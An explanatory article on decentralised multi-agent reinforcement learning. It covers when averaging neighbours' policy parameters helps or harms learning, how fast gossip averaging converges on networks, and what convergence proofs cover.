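# Mixing neighbours' policy parameters in decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning: when averaging helps and when it harms learning

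## What it means for learning agents to mix policy parameters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once. In the decentralised form, no central trainer collects their data or directs their updates, so each agent improves its decision rule from its own experience. If the agents can send each other messages, an agent can also mix from time to time, which means blending the numbers that define its neighbours' decision rules into its own. Mixing sometimes gives an agent a better rule than it would have learned alone in the same time, but sometimes spoils what it had learned.

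Mixing policy parameters predates deep learning. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Tan asked whether cooperating learners outperform the same number of independent ones, and how much communication this takes. The agents were simulated hunters chasing prey on a grid, and one way they cooperated was to average their decision rules at regular intervals. The hunters stored those rules as tables, but today's agents usually use neural networks, which makes the effect of averaging much harder to predict.

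### The learning problem of one agent

Connected vehicles are one example. *Communication-Efficient Soft Actor-Critic Policy Collaboration via Regulated Segment Mixture* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates 14 vehicles on a one-way lane shaped like a figure eight, where traffic crosses its own path in the middle. Five vehicles follow a standard model of human driving. The other nine are learning agents that control only their own speed.

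The state of this environment is the position and speed of every vehicle. A car's observation includes only its own position and speed and those of the one vehicle ahead and the one behind. Every tenth of a second, the car chooses an acceleration between −3 and +3 metres per second squared as its action and receives a reward equal to the normalised average speed of all vehicles on the road. A collision ends the run.

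An agent that chased only the next reward would drive badly, so the aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 69 steps ahead, about seven seconds of driving, counts half as much as an immediate one.

An agent's policy is its decision rule, a function from observations to actions or to a probability distribution over actions. When a neural network computes this function, its weights are the policy parameters, written θ. Each car's policy network turns the car's observation into the mean and spread of a bell curve, then draws an acceleration from that curve. The message volumes that Yu and colleagues report imply that θ has roughly 68,000 numbers per car.

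Many methods train a second network alongside the policy. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, give the usual division of labour: an actor (the policy) selects actions, and a critic estimates how much return to expect, which guides the actor's updates. The critic may estimate V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy, or Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The difference between them is the advantage:

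A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Braking gently before the crossing has a positive advantage if it leads to more return than the car's usual behaviour there. The learning algorithm then shifts θ to make gentle braking more likely. The traffic study uses soft actor-critic, which also adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random, so that the car keeps exploring.

### Learning locally, then mixing

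An agent that mixes parameters alternates between two phases. In the local phase, it acts, records what happened and updates its networks as if no other agent were learning. In the mixing phase, it receives parameters from its neighbours, the agents whose messages can reach it directly at that moment, and moves its own parameters towards theirs. The next local phase starts from the mixed policy.

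In the traffic study, each car updates its critic at every time step and its policy at every tenth. A mixing round follows every eighth policy update, or about every eight seconds of simulated driving. On the figure-eight road, any learning car within 90 metres is a neighbour, so the set of neighbours changes as the cars move. The cars send their policy parameters but not their critics, because the critic has less influence on which action a car takes.

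Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, describe the same cycle of local learning, exchange and aggregation for systems such as traffic lights and power grids. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) applies it to agents that have only some parameter blocks in common. Each agent fine-tunes its own copies of the blocks, and then all agents that hold a given block replace their copies with the average.

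A single formula covers most forms of the mixing step:

θ_mix = θ + ζ(θ̃ − θ)

Here θ is the agent's own parameter vector, and θ̃, the reference policy, is a vector the agent has built from the parameters it received. The formula can be written as (1 − ζ)θ + ζθ̃, so the mixing weight ζ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the new parameters that comes from outside. At ζ = 0 the agent ignores its neighbours, and at ζ = 1 it discards its own parameters.

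The most common choice is an equal average. An agent with n neighbours takes θ̃ to be the mean of their parameters and lets each of the n + 1 policies, its own included, count the same. Its own share is then 1/(n + 1), which gives

ζ = 1 − 1/(n + 1)

With four neighbours, ζ = 0.8. Suppose that a certain weight is 1.0 in the agent's network and 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in those of its neighbours. The neighbours' mean is 0.3, and the mixed weight is 1.0 + 0.8 × (0.3 − 1.0) = 0.44, which is also the plain average of the five numbers. (An earlier paper by the same group, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent PPO via Regulated Segment Mixture in Internet of Vehicles*, prints the weight as 1 − 1/n. That would leave an agent with a single neighbour unchanged, so the later formula is the one to use.)

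This agent's own parameters have a weight of only one fifth in the round's average. For a car with all eight other learners in range, the weight would be one ninth. In an equal average, this weight depends only on the number of neighbours, not on how well they drive.

How much the agent's behaviour changes depends on ζ and on the distance between θ̃ and θ. If the cars began with identical weights and have made only a few updates since they last mixed, the vectors may be so close together that ζ = 0.8 hardly changes anything. After the cars have learned separately for a long time, the same ζ can give an agent a policy far from any it has tried. The formula also averages weights rather than actions, and a neural network's output is not linear in its weights. When one car would brake and another would accelerate, the mixed policy's action will not necessarily be in between.

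Adopting a neighbour's policy in full avoids this last difficulty. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023) studies large populations in which each agent responds to the crowd as a whole. Agents broadcast their policies together with a score, and a neighbour may adopt one of those policies. Some agent has already learned the adopted policy as a whole, unlike an averaged policy, which is new and which no agent has yet used.

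### Other things that agents can share

Mixing differs from parameter sharing, which usually means training one network centrally for every agent. Under parameter sharing, the experience of all agents updates a single θ, and they all act with its current version. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Hari and colleagues, 2020) compared parameter sharing with fully independent learning, using 11 learning algorithms on three cooperative tasks, and found that parameter sharing consistently did better. This result is encouraging for mixing but does not show that it works, because mixing agents hold separate copies of θ that drift apart between rounds.

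Mixing is equivalent to central training in one limiting case. If all agents start from the same weights, take one plain gradient step each and then average exactly over the whole group, they reach the same weights as a central trainer that takes one step along the average of their gradients. The equivalence breaks if agents take more than one local step before averaging, or average over only part of the group. The terminology is confusing here because Ding and Pournaras also use "parameter-sharing" for the exchange of weights between peers.

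Agents can instead send each other experience, the record of their observations, actions and rewards. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) used this approach in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. On tasks with rare rewards, their agents learned in fewer steps and reached higher returns than the alternatives they tested. Tan noted that only agents of the same kind can exchange policies, but hunters with different fields of vision can still learn from each other's episodes if they can interpret them.

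A gradient is a narrower message that gives the direction in which to change a particular set of weights. It is most useful to a receiver with the same or similar weights. In *Communication-Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), learners send gradients to a central controller, skipping some transmissions to save bandwidth.

Sharing observations is different because it changes what an agent knows when it acts. A car that relies on reports from beyond its own view needs a radio link whenever it drives, whereas one that mixed parameters during training can drive with the link switched off. Sharing observations can also slow training, as it did for Tan's hunters when they had a very short range of vision.

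The method closest to mixing policy parameters is averaging only the critics' parameters. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), each agent sees only its own reward but aims to maximise the average reward of the whole network. Neighbours average their critics' parameters until they agree on an estimate of that average reward, and each agent then uses the estimate to improve its own policy, which it never shares. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) similarly replaces each agent's critic parameters with a weighted sum of the agents' critic parameters.

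Agents have more reason to agree on a critic than on a policy. Zhang and colleagues assume that every agent observes the full state and everyone's actions, so for any set of policies there is one correct value function for all critics to approach. The policies have no such shared target, because the best team may be one whose members behave differently. A proof that averaged critics converge therefore does not show that averaged policies do.

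### Separate copies of a task, or one shared environment

The literature on mixing applies the word "agents" to two quite different arrangements, and a result obtained in one may fail in the other.

Agents may work in separate copies of a task, where no agent's actions affect another. Chen and colleagues call this parallel reinforcement learning, in which several workers look for one common policy in independent instances of the same problem. For example, each learner in *Gossip-based Actor-Learner Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Assran, Romoff and colleagues, 2019) plays Atari games in its own simulators, makes one local update and then averages its parameters equally with those of its peers. *Communication Efficient Parallel Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of cars that are far apart.

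When the agents' copies of the environment are identical, the same policy is best for all of them, and a neighbour's experience is more data about the agent's own problem. The most an agent can gain from sharing is therefore the benefit of the whole group's experience. *Communication Efficient Parallel Reinforcement Learning* gives a convergence rate of 1/√(MT) for M agents after T steps, against 1/√T for one agent, so the group does as well as a single learner with M times the experience. The copies can also differ. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022), which studies federated rather than peer-to-peer learning, has agents balance poles of different lengths on a cart. A policy averaged over these agents is a compromise between their different problems.

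Alternatively, the agents act in one shared environment. Their joint actions determine what happens next and what reward each receives, so each agent is part of the world the others have to learn. Terry and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two learners, Alice and Bob. Alice adjusts to Bob's policy, then Bob adjusts to Alice's new one, which leaves what Alice knew about Bob slightly out of date. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

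When agents learn in separate copies of an environment, the expected return of agent i depends only on its own parameters, Jᵢ(θᵢ), whereas in a shared environment it depends on every agent's parameters, Jᵢ(θ₁, …, θ_N). When cars on the same road mix parameters, many of the θs change at once, and each car then faces traffic that behaves differently from the traffic it learned in. This may help, since cars with similar policies could be easier to anticipate. It may also do harm, for instance where a car on a slip road and a car on the motorway need to respond differently and their observations do not reveal which is which.

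Agents can exchange parameters through a server or directly, whether they learn in separate copies of an environment or share one. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning Federated Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) separates federated reinforcement learning, where a central server typically does the averaging, from decentralised learning, where agents exchange parameters peer to peer. Ding and Pournaras stress the distinction between separate and shared environments, noting that one participant's updates alter the data that the others collect in decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning, but not in decentralised federated learning.

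The traffic study uses one arrangement in its analysis and the other in its simulation. Yu and colleagues analyse each car as a separate decision problem, in which the next state depends on the current state and that car's action. Their simulation puts nine learning cars on one road. A guarantee derived from the analysis applies to a car whose surroundings follow fixed rules, but in the simulation the other eight cars keep changing their behaviour as they learn.

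### A testable question

"Does mixing help?" becomes a question for experiment once the comparison is fixed. Train the agents twice, with mixing and without it, and allow each agent the same number T of environment steps both times. Then measure every agent's return:

Δᵢ(T) = Jᵢ(with mixing, after T steps) − Jᵢ(learning alone, after T steps)

Mixing has helped agent i if Δᵢ(T) is positive and harmed it if Δᵢ(T) is negative. "Alone" here means without exchanging parameters. On a shared road, the other cars are still present and still learning, each from its own experience. Counting environment steps keeps the comparison fair when real driving is the scarce resource, but it leaves out communication, which must be measured separately.

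The subscript i matters because a rise in the average can hide an agent that has got worse. Yu and colleagues' cars all receive the same reward, the average speed on the road, so their returns don't show which car's policy has deteriorated. Finding that car would take a separate measurement, such as how often each car brakes hard.

The choice of T also matters. Tan's pairs of hunters averaged their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps, and at all three intervals they learned faster than independent hunters. The independent hunters eventually caught up, so an experiment would show a clear gain from averaging if it stopped early, but none if it tested only fully trained hunters.

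## What averaging over a network does, and how fast agents agree

Tan's hunters averaged their policies in pairs, so one exchange left both with the same policy. On a road or in a power grid, an agent can usually communicate with only a few others, so what it learns takes several rounds of mixing to spread. The mathematics of this process comes mostly from supervised learning, where a program adjusts its parameters to reduce its error, or loss, on examples collected in advance. For an agent that maximises a return J, the loss f corresponds to −J.

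### Decentralised gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network. From a small random sample of data, it estimates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. In decentralised SGD, every agent does this with its own data and then averages with its neighbours. Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*, set out the two phases. First, agent i takes a local step:

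θᵢ′ = θᵢ − ηgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the agent's estimate of the gradient of its own loss fᵢ, and η is the step size. Then it averages the results across its neighbourhood:

θᵢ ← Wᵢ₁θ₁′ + Wᵢ₂θ₂′ + … + Wᵢₙθₙ′

The sum runs over all n agents, but Wᵢⱼ is zero unless agent j is agent i or one of its neighbours. These weights form the mixing matrix W, and each of its rows adds up to 1. In the mixing formula θ + ζ(θ̃ − θ), the mixing weight ζ is 1 − Wᵢᵢ, and the reference policy θ̃ is a weighted mean of the neighbours' parameters. The agents aim for a single θ that minimises the average loss f = (f₁ + … + fₙ)/n.

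The two phases can also be reversed. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) have each agent average first and then subtract a gradient computed at its old parameters. Their analysis holds for both orders, but averaging first lets an agent compute its gradient while it waits for its neighbours' parameters.

### How fast a ring agrees

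Suppose four agents stand in a ring, each in contact with the agent on either side. Every agent gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each neighbour. To isolate the effect of averaging, let there be no local steps and only one parameter per agent, with starting values 0, 4, 8 and 4. After one round the values are:

- agent 1: (0 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8/3
- agent 2: (4 + 0 + 8)/3 = 4
- agent 3: (8 + 4 + 4)/3 = 16/3
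- agent 4: (4 + 8 + 0)/3 = 4

The average is still 4, but the outlying agents are now 4/3 away from it instead of 4. The usual measure of disagreement is the consensus distance, the root mean square distance of the agents' parameters from their average θ̄:

Ξ = √( (‖θ₁ − θ̄‖² + … + ‖θₙ − θ̄‖²)/n )

In the example, Ξ falls from 2.83 to 0.94, a third of its initial value. On this ring, it would shrink by the same factor from any other starting values.

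In larger rings, the speed depends on how the disagreement is arranged. Certain patterns of disagreement, the eigenvectors of W, keep their shape during a round and only shrink. The factor by which each one shrinks is its eigenvalue λ. For a ring with weights of 1/3, the eigenvalues are

λₖ = (1 + 2cos(2πk/n))/3, for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1

In the k = 0 pattern, all agents hold the same value. Its eigenvalue is 1, because averaging equal values leaves them unchanged. Among the other eigenvalues, the one with the largest absolute value belongs to the pattern that decays most slowly. The spectral gap is 1 minus that absolute value, so a large gap means fast agreement.

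| Agents in the ring | Slowest factor per round | Rounds to cut disagreement tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.805 | 11 |
| 16 | 0.949 | 45 |
| 32 | 0.987 | 179 |

Beyond the smallest rings, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of averaging rounds needed to agree by about four. The disagreement that shrinks most slowly is a single long wave, in which parameters rise gradually along half of the ring and fall along the other half. Each agent is then close to the mean of its two neighbours, so averaging barely changes its parameters. If neighbours instead alternate between high and low values, a single round removes two thirds of the disagreement, even in a ring of 32 agents.

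Extra links speed up agreement but require more messages per round. For a network of six nodes, *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) counts 12 transmissions per round on a ring and 30 if every node contacts every other. The ring can still need more transmissions in total. With weights of 1/3, it takes six rounds, or 72 transmissions, to cut its slowest disagreement tenfold, whereas the fully connected network reaches exact agreement with 30 if all six nodes can reach each other.

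### Whose parameters count

The average in the ring of four stayed at 4 because each column of W adds up to 1, as each row does, so every agent's parameters have the same total weight in the round. A matrix of non-negative weights with these row and column sums is called doubly stochastic. If the network is connected and each agent keeps some weight on itself, repeated mixing with such a matrix brings all agents to the plain average of their starting parameters.

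An equal average, in which an agent gives itself and each neighbour the same weight, does not always have this property. Take three cars in a line, where only the middle one is in range of both others. Each outer car weights itself and the middle car at 1/2, while the middle car weights all three at 1/3. The rows add up to 1, which makes W row-stochastic, but the middle column adds up to 4/3. The cars will still come to agree, but on an average in which the middle car's starting parameters count for 3/7 and those of each outer car for 2/7. The imbalance is much larger if one car is in range of eight others that cannot reach each other. Its starting parameters then get 36% of the weight and those of every other car get 8%, regardless of how well each car drives.

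Koloskova and colleagues give a common remedy, the Metropolis–Hastings weights. Each pair of neighbours uses the smaller of the two weights they would have given each other in an equal average, and each agent keeps the remaining weight for itself. This makes W symmetric and doubly stochastic, and neighbours only need to tell each other how many neighbours they have.

Unequal influence may also be deliberate, for instance when some agents have more data. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning*, compare two ways to give agents unequal weights. One is to multiply each agent's loss by its intended weight and mix with a doubly stochastic matrix. The other is to leave the losses unchanged and mix with a row-stochastic matrix whose long-run average has the intended weights. They prove that the second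 can converge faster even when its spectral gap is smaller, and advise giving the most heavily weighted agents the most neighbours. Their proofs are for gradient tracking, a variant of decentralised SGD in which agents also exchange running estimates of the overall gradient.

### The gain: less noise

Averaging helps because gradient estimates are noisy. With doubly stochastic weights, the average of all agents' parameters moves by the average of their gradients:

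θ̄ ← θ̄ − η(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

If the errors in these n gradients are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. With 16 agents, the typical error is a quarter of one agent's. When noise is the main obstacle to learning, n agents can therefore reach a given accuracy in about 1/n of the steps one agent needs. This is called linear speed-up. It saves time but not computation, because the group still evaluates about as many gradients in total as one agent would.

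Lian and colleagues proved such a speed-up for decentralised SGD, and say they were the first to do so. They also observed it when training an image classifier. One machine needed about 80 epochs to reduce the training loss to 0.2, while 4, 8 and 16 machines needed about 20, 10 and 5. The machines were connected in a ring, and in the 16-machine run each was also linked to a machine on the far side.

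### The costs: disagreement and drift

In central training, all gradients refer to the same parameters. In decentralised training, each agent computes its gradient at its own θᵢ, and the further these lie from θ̄, the less their average gradient tells the group about the loss at θ̄. Mixing reduces the distance, but every local step creates more of it. If the local steps push the agents apart by an amount s in the same pattern every round, and mixing shrinks that pattern by a positive factor λ, then the disagreement settles at

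λs/(1 − λ)

For the slowest pattern, this is half of s in a ring of four agents and 77 times s in a ring of 32. Such a constant push arises when agents have different losses, because each agent's updates keep moving it toward its own optimum.

Random noise does much less damage, since it has no preferred pattern and changes from round to round. Earlier proofs nevertheless treated all noise as if it fell into the slowest pattern. Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, replaced this worst case, λ²/(1 − λ²) for the slowest λ, with the average of that expression over all patterns. For the ring of 32, the worst case is about 38 and the average about 3.5. This helps to explain why sparse networks often train almost as well as dense ones when the agents have similar data, which had puzzled researchers. To test this, Takezawa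 and colleagues built networks of 200 nodes with the same spectral gap but different values for the other eigenvalues. The final loss rose with the average, in line with their theory. Where agents have different data, their bound still depends on the spectral gap, and they consider this unavoidable.

A second problem, drift, appears when agents take several local steps between rounds of mixing. The best-known algorithm of this kind is federated averaging, also called local SGD. A server sends its current parameters to all participants, each takes K steps of SGD on its own data, and the server averages the results and starts again. In terms of W, this is K − 1 steps without mixing, followed by one in which every weight is 1/n.

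Drift can be seen in a small example where two agents share a single parameter θ. The first has loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the second has loss 2(θ − 10)², which is lowest at 10 and rises four times as steeply. Their average loss is lowest at 8. Both agents follow exact gradients with step size 0.1 and average fully at each mixing round. If they average after every step, they settle at 8. If they average after every 10 steps, they settle at about 6.0, and if each runs to its own optimum before averaging, they get 5. The consensus distance is zero right after each mixing round, even in the last two cases, where the agents miss the optimum of 8.

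The error arises because the two losses differ in curvature. The second agent soon reaches its optimum and stops, so the steepness of its loss no longer affects the average. If both losses were equally steep, averaging the two optima would give the right answer however many local steps the agents took. *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for federated averaging with convex, or bowl-shaped, losses. It compares two ways for a participant to use K gradients per round. If the participant computes all of them at the same point and averages them into one step, part of the error shrinks only as 1/R over R rounds, however large K is. If it takes K successive steps, that part can shrink as 1/(KR), but the steps add other errors, which grow with the differences between the participants' curvatures and between their gradients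 at the best shared parameters. Many local steps therefore help when noise is low and the participants' losses have similar shapes.

### The standard convergence bound

Koloskova and colleagues combine these effects in one bound, which also covers losses that are not bowl-shaped, such as those of neural networks. Suppose training continues until the squared gradient of f at the average parameters θ̄, averaged over all steps so far, is no more than ε. With a suitable step size, and leaving out constant factors, the number of steps T is at most

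T ~ LF₀ · [ σ²/(nε²) + (Dτ + σ√(pτ))/(pε^(3/2)) + τ/(pε) ]

F₀ is the distance of the initial loss from the minimum, and L limits how abruptly gradients can change. As before, σ² is the variance of one agent's gradient noise. D measures how much the agents' true gradients differ from their average, τ is the number of local steps per mixing round, and p is the share of the squared disagreement that one round is sure to remove. For a fixed symmetric W, p equals 1 − λ², where λ is the slowest factor. Some papers call p, rather than 1 − |λ|, the spectral gap. A fully connected network with equal weights has p = 1, but p shrinks in proportion to 1/n² on a ring and to 1/n on a grid whose opposite edges join.

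The first term comes from gradient noise, and it is divided by n, which gives the linear speed-up. It does not contain p, τ or D. As the target ε gets smaller, this term outgrows the others, so in a long enough run agents on a ring learn as fast as agents on a fully connected network.

In the second term, Dτ/p accounts for drift. It grows with the differences between agents and the number of local steps, and it is larger when the network is slow to agree. The part with σ accounts for the disagreement that noise creates. The third term remains even without noise or differences between agents, because information needs time to cross the network.

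Since p and τ appear in the bound only as the ratio τ/p, a sparse network and infrequent mixing have the same effect on it. For the ring of 32 agents, p is about 0.025, so mixing after every step gives the same bound as mixing every 39 steps in a fully connected network.

Training "long enough" for linear speed-up may take a very large number of steps. For a ring, Lian and colleagues could guarantee linear speed-up only if the number of agents, n, grows no faster than the ninth root of the number of steps, or the thirteenth root if agents have different data. Under the ninth-root condition, doubling the number of agents requires 512 times as many steps. The measured speed-up on 8 machines shows that this guarantee is very pessimistic. For a ring of agents with identical data, Takezawa and colleagues lowered the number of steps before the first term dominates from the order of n⁷ to n⁵.

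The drift term, by contrast, reflects a real limit. Koloskova and colleagues construct noise-free, bowl-shaped losses on which decentralised SGD needs a number of steps proportional to D for any fixed W that does not average fully. In their experiments with 25 agents on a least-squares problem, neither the network nor the differences between agents affected the number of steps to a fixed accuracy when noise was high. Without noise, both did, and a tenfold increase in D² multiplied the number of steps by about √10.

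The bound is also limited for neural networks, because a small gradient at θ̄ means that the loss is nearly flat there but does not guarantee that it is low.

### From distributed computing to neural networks

The idea that agents can reach a common average by communicating only with neighbours is older than deep learning. Colin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives*, name Tsitsiklis's 1984 thesis as one of the earliest references. According to the history in *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026), Tsitsiklis and colleagues later showed that gradient methods with such averaging converge much as centralised ones do, provided that message delays are bounded.

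In the 2000s, Kempe and colleagues and then Boyd and colleagues studied gossip averaging, in which agents exchange values with randomly chosen partners. In Boyd's version, the agents share no clock. An agent wakes at a random moment and picks a neighbour, and both move to the average of their two values. Disagreement still shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the spectral gap.

Lian and colleagues argued in 2017 that decentralised training could be better than centralised training even where a server was available. Researchers had long seen it as a compromise for networks without a central node. In a ring, each machine exchanges messages with only two others at every step, whereas a central server must exchange them with all n machines. On slow networks, their decentralised version trained up to ten times faster than centralised ones. Around the same time, McMahan and colleagues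 introduced federated averaging, in which machines still use a server but contact it less often.

Koloskova and colleagues brought these lines of work together in 2020. Their analysis covers networks that change over time. It requires disagreement to shrink only on average over a block of rounds, so the network need not be connected in any single round. This is useful for moving vehicles, which lose and regain contact. However, the analysis assumes a symmetric, doubly stochastic W in every round, and an equal average among cars with different numbers of neighbours does not meet this condition.

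### More rounds, a late merge and the spread of influence

Mixing several times after each gradient step makes a sparse network behave more like a dense one. With Q rounds, the slowest pattern shrinks by a factor of λ^Q instead of λ. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps*, trained a small image classifier on a ring of 50 nodes. Raising Q from 1 to 5 clearly improved the results, but central training still did better at Q = 20. By comparing two theoretical upper bounds, they conclude that a gap would remain even with infinitely many rounds. This cannot hold in the limit, because every agent would then have the exact average after each step and the algorithm would be the same as central training. A simpler explanation for the gap at Q = 20 is that twenty rounds on a ring of 50 with weights of 1/3 still leave 90% of the slowest pattern.

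Agents can also save most of their communication for the end. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, trained image classifiers on up to 32 agents with very different data. In each round, an agent contacted one random peer with probability 0.2, or about 60 times in 300 rounds. On the full range of images, the agents' own models did little better than models trained with no contact. But averaging all the models once, after the last round, raised accuracy sharply. Averaging models trained with no contact gave accuracy close to zero, so the occasional communication had kept the models compatible enough to average, even though they still differed.

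Zhu and colleagues also found that a fixed number of fully connected rounds helped more late in training than early. They explain this by comparing the consensus distance with the gradient at θ̄. Early on, the gradient is large enough to give a clear direction despite the disagreement. Near a solution it is small, and the same disagreement can outweigh it. On this basis they prove that the merged model can match the convergence rate of central training under special assumptions, including that the loss becomes more sharply curved as it falls.

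Each round of averaging also passes on the effects of individual training examples, whether useful or harmful. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, measure this by comparing other agents' losses with and without the update that one example caused. In a ring with weights of 1/3, a third of a change in one agent's parameters reaches each neighbour after one round, and a ninth reaches the agents two places away after two. Local training between rounds can amplify or dampen the change, depending on the curvature of each agent's loss along the way. An example's influence therefore depends on the example itself, on the network position of the agent that trained on it and on the agents that pass its effect on. In a test with 16 nodes, influence faded with distance from the source.

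### Where reinforcement learning differs

The convergence results above assume that each agent draws its data from a fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, the data depends on the agent's policy. If mixing makes a car drive more cautiously, for example, it will encounter larger gaps and slower traffic, and its next gradients will come from those situations. An agent can still estimate its gradient correctly if it discards old data and collects new experience after each round. But soft actor-critic and many other methods reuse stored experience, most of which comes from policies the agent no longer has.

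Intermediate parameters also matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because each agent acts with its own parameters throughout training. A poor policy earns less reward, may cause accidents, and fills the agent's data with the results of its mistakes. In supervised learning, the agents' own models can perform badly without harm until a final merge, because nobody has to use them before then.

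The theory also assumes that each agent's loss fᵢ is a fixed function of its own parameters. This holds when each agent has its own copy of the task, but not in a shared environment, where a neighbour's local steps change fᵢ even between rounds of mixing. Convergence proofs for policies have to restrict this effect or assume it does not occur.

Sharing an environment also weakens the gain from averaging, because the agents' errors are no longer independent. Nine cars in the same traffic jam record nine views of one event. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

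σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

instead of σ²/n. With 16 agents and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to σ²/4, which is no better than four independent agents would achieve. Adding more agents could never bring it below σ²/5.

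## What is proved when the averaged parameters are policies

The convergence bound for decentralised SGD applies to any sufficiently smooth loss, and the negative return −J can be such a loss. Researchers have extended such proofs to reinforcement learning, but depending on the algorithm, the agents average critics, one policy for several tasks, or copies of a policy for the whole team. Few of these theorems apply to cars that share a road and average their own driving policies.

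### What changes when the loss is a negative return

An agent's policy determines which data it collects. Let h be a trajectory (the record of one run), R(h) its return, and p(h|θ) the probability that an agent with parameters θ produces it. The gradient of the expected return is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(h) ∇ log p(h|θ) ]

where the expectation runs over trajectories produced with θ itself. A trajectory recorded with old parameters therefore gives a biased estimate of the gradient at the new ones. To remove the bias, an agent can multiply the trajectory's contribution by p(h|θ_new)/p(h|θ_old). The environment's own probabilities cancel, which leaves the ratio of new to old action probabilities, multiplied over all steps.

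Such products quickly become extreme. A trajectory of 100 steps gets a weight of 131 if mixing makes every recorded action 5% more likely, and 0.006 if it makes every action 5% less likely. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) use these weights to connect successive gradient estimates in *Decentralized Natural Policy Gradient with Variance Reduction for Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their proof assumes that the variance of the weights is bounded, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

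Consecutive steps of a run also resemble each other, so a batch of them holds less information than its size suggests. Proofs usually assume that the influence of the starting state fades at a geometric rate, as κqᵗ after t steps. In the analysis by Ren, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *A Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm*, the squared sampling error for a batch of B steps is then at most proportional to

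(κ + 1 − q)/(B(1 − q))

With κ = 1 and q = 0.99, the bound treats B consecutive steps like about B/100 independent ones.

Actor-critic methods add a bias because they estimate the gradient with an imperfect critic. Ren and colleagues point out that smaller policy steps do not remove this bias. Averaging over agents does not remove it either if their critics err in the same direction.

Finally, the return is rarely concave in θ, so most proofs show only that the agents approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point may be the best policy, only a local maximum, or even a minimum.

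### Averaging critics while each agent keeps its own policy

In a cooperative team, critics are a natural thing to average because values add up. Suppose N agents act in one environment, agent i receives its own reward rᵢ, and the team wants to maximise the average reward. For any fixed set of policies,

Q_team(s, a) = (Q₁(s, a) + … + Q_N(s, a))/N

Here s is the full state, a contains everyone's actions, and Qᵢ is the expected return computed from agent i's reward. Each agent can learn from its own reward, and averaging the agents' values gives the team value they all need. If the critics are linear, so that each value is a weighted sum of fixed features, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the values.

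No such identity holds for policies, so agents need another reason to agree on a policy, such as facing the same task or having interchangeable roles.

In the critic-averaging algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, the policies change on a slower time scale than the critics, so each critic evaluates a nearly fixed team even though every agent is learning. Each agent also follows its own part of the gradient of the same team return, J(θ₁, …, θ_N), so small simultaneous updates add up to one gradient step for the whole team. This is how critic averaging handles non-stationarity, but it relies on every agent observing the full state. The guarantee holds for linear critics and is asymptotic, so it gives no rate.

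Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave a convergence rate in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Their agents exchange linear critics and noisy rewards, but not actions or policies. They need fewer rounds of communication because they collect a large batch of experience before each update. The basic algorithm reaches a stationary point, up to the error of the linear critic.

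A variant uses the natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in action probabilities rather than in parameters. Its return comes within ε, plus approximation errors, of the global optimum after about ε⁻³ ln(1/ε) environment steps. The proof assumes that the policies produced during training reach the situations an optimal team would encounter often enough. It also assumes that moving the parameters in any direction changes the action probabilities, which rules out redundant parameters.

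With neural critics, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging values. Dai, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence*, nearly restore the equivalence by using very wide networks that all start from the same weights. They train one layer and keep its weights within a fixed distance of their initial values. In that region, the output of a wide enough network is almost linear in its weights.

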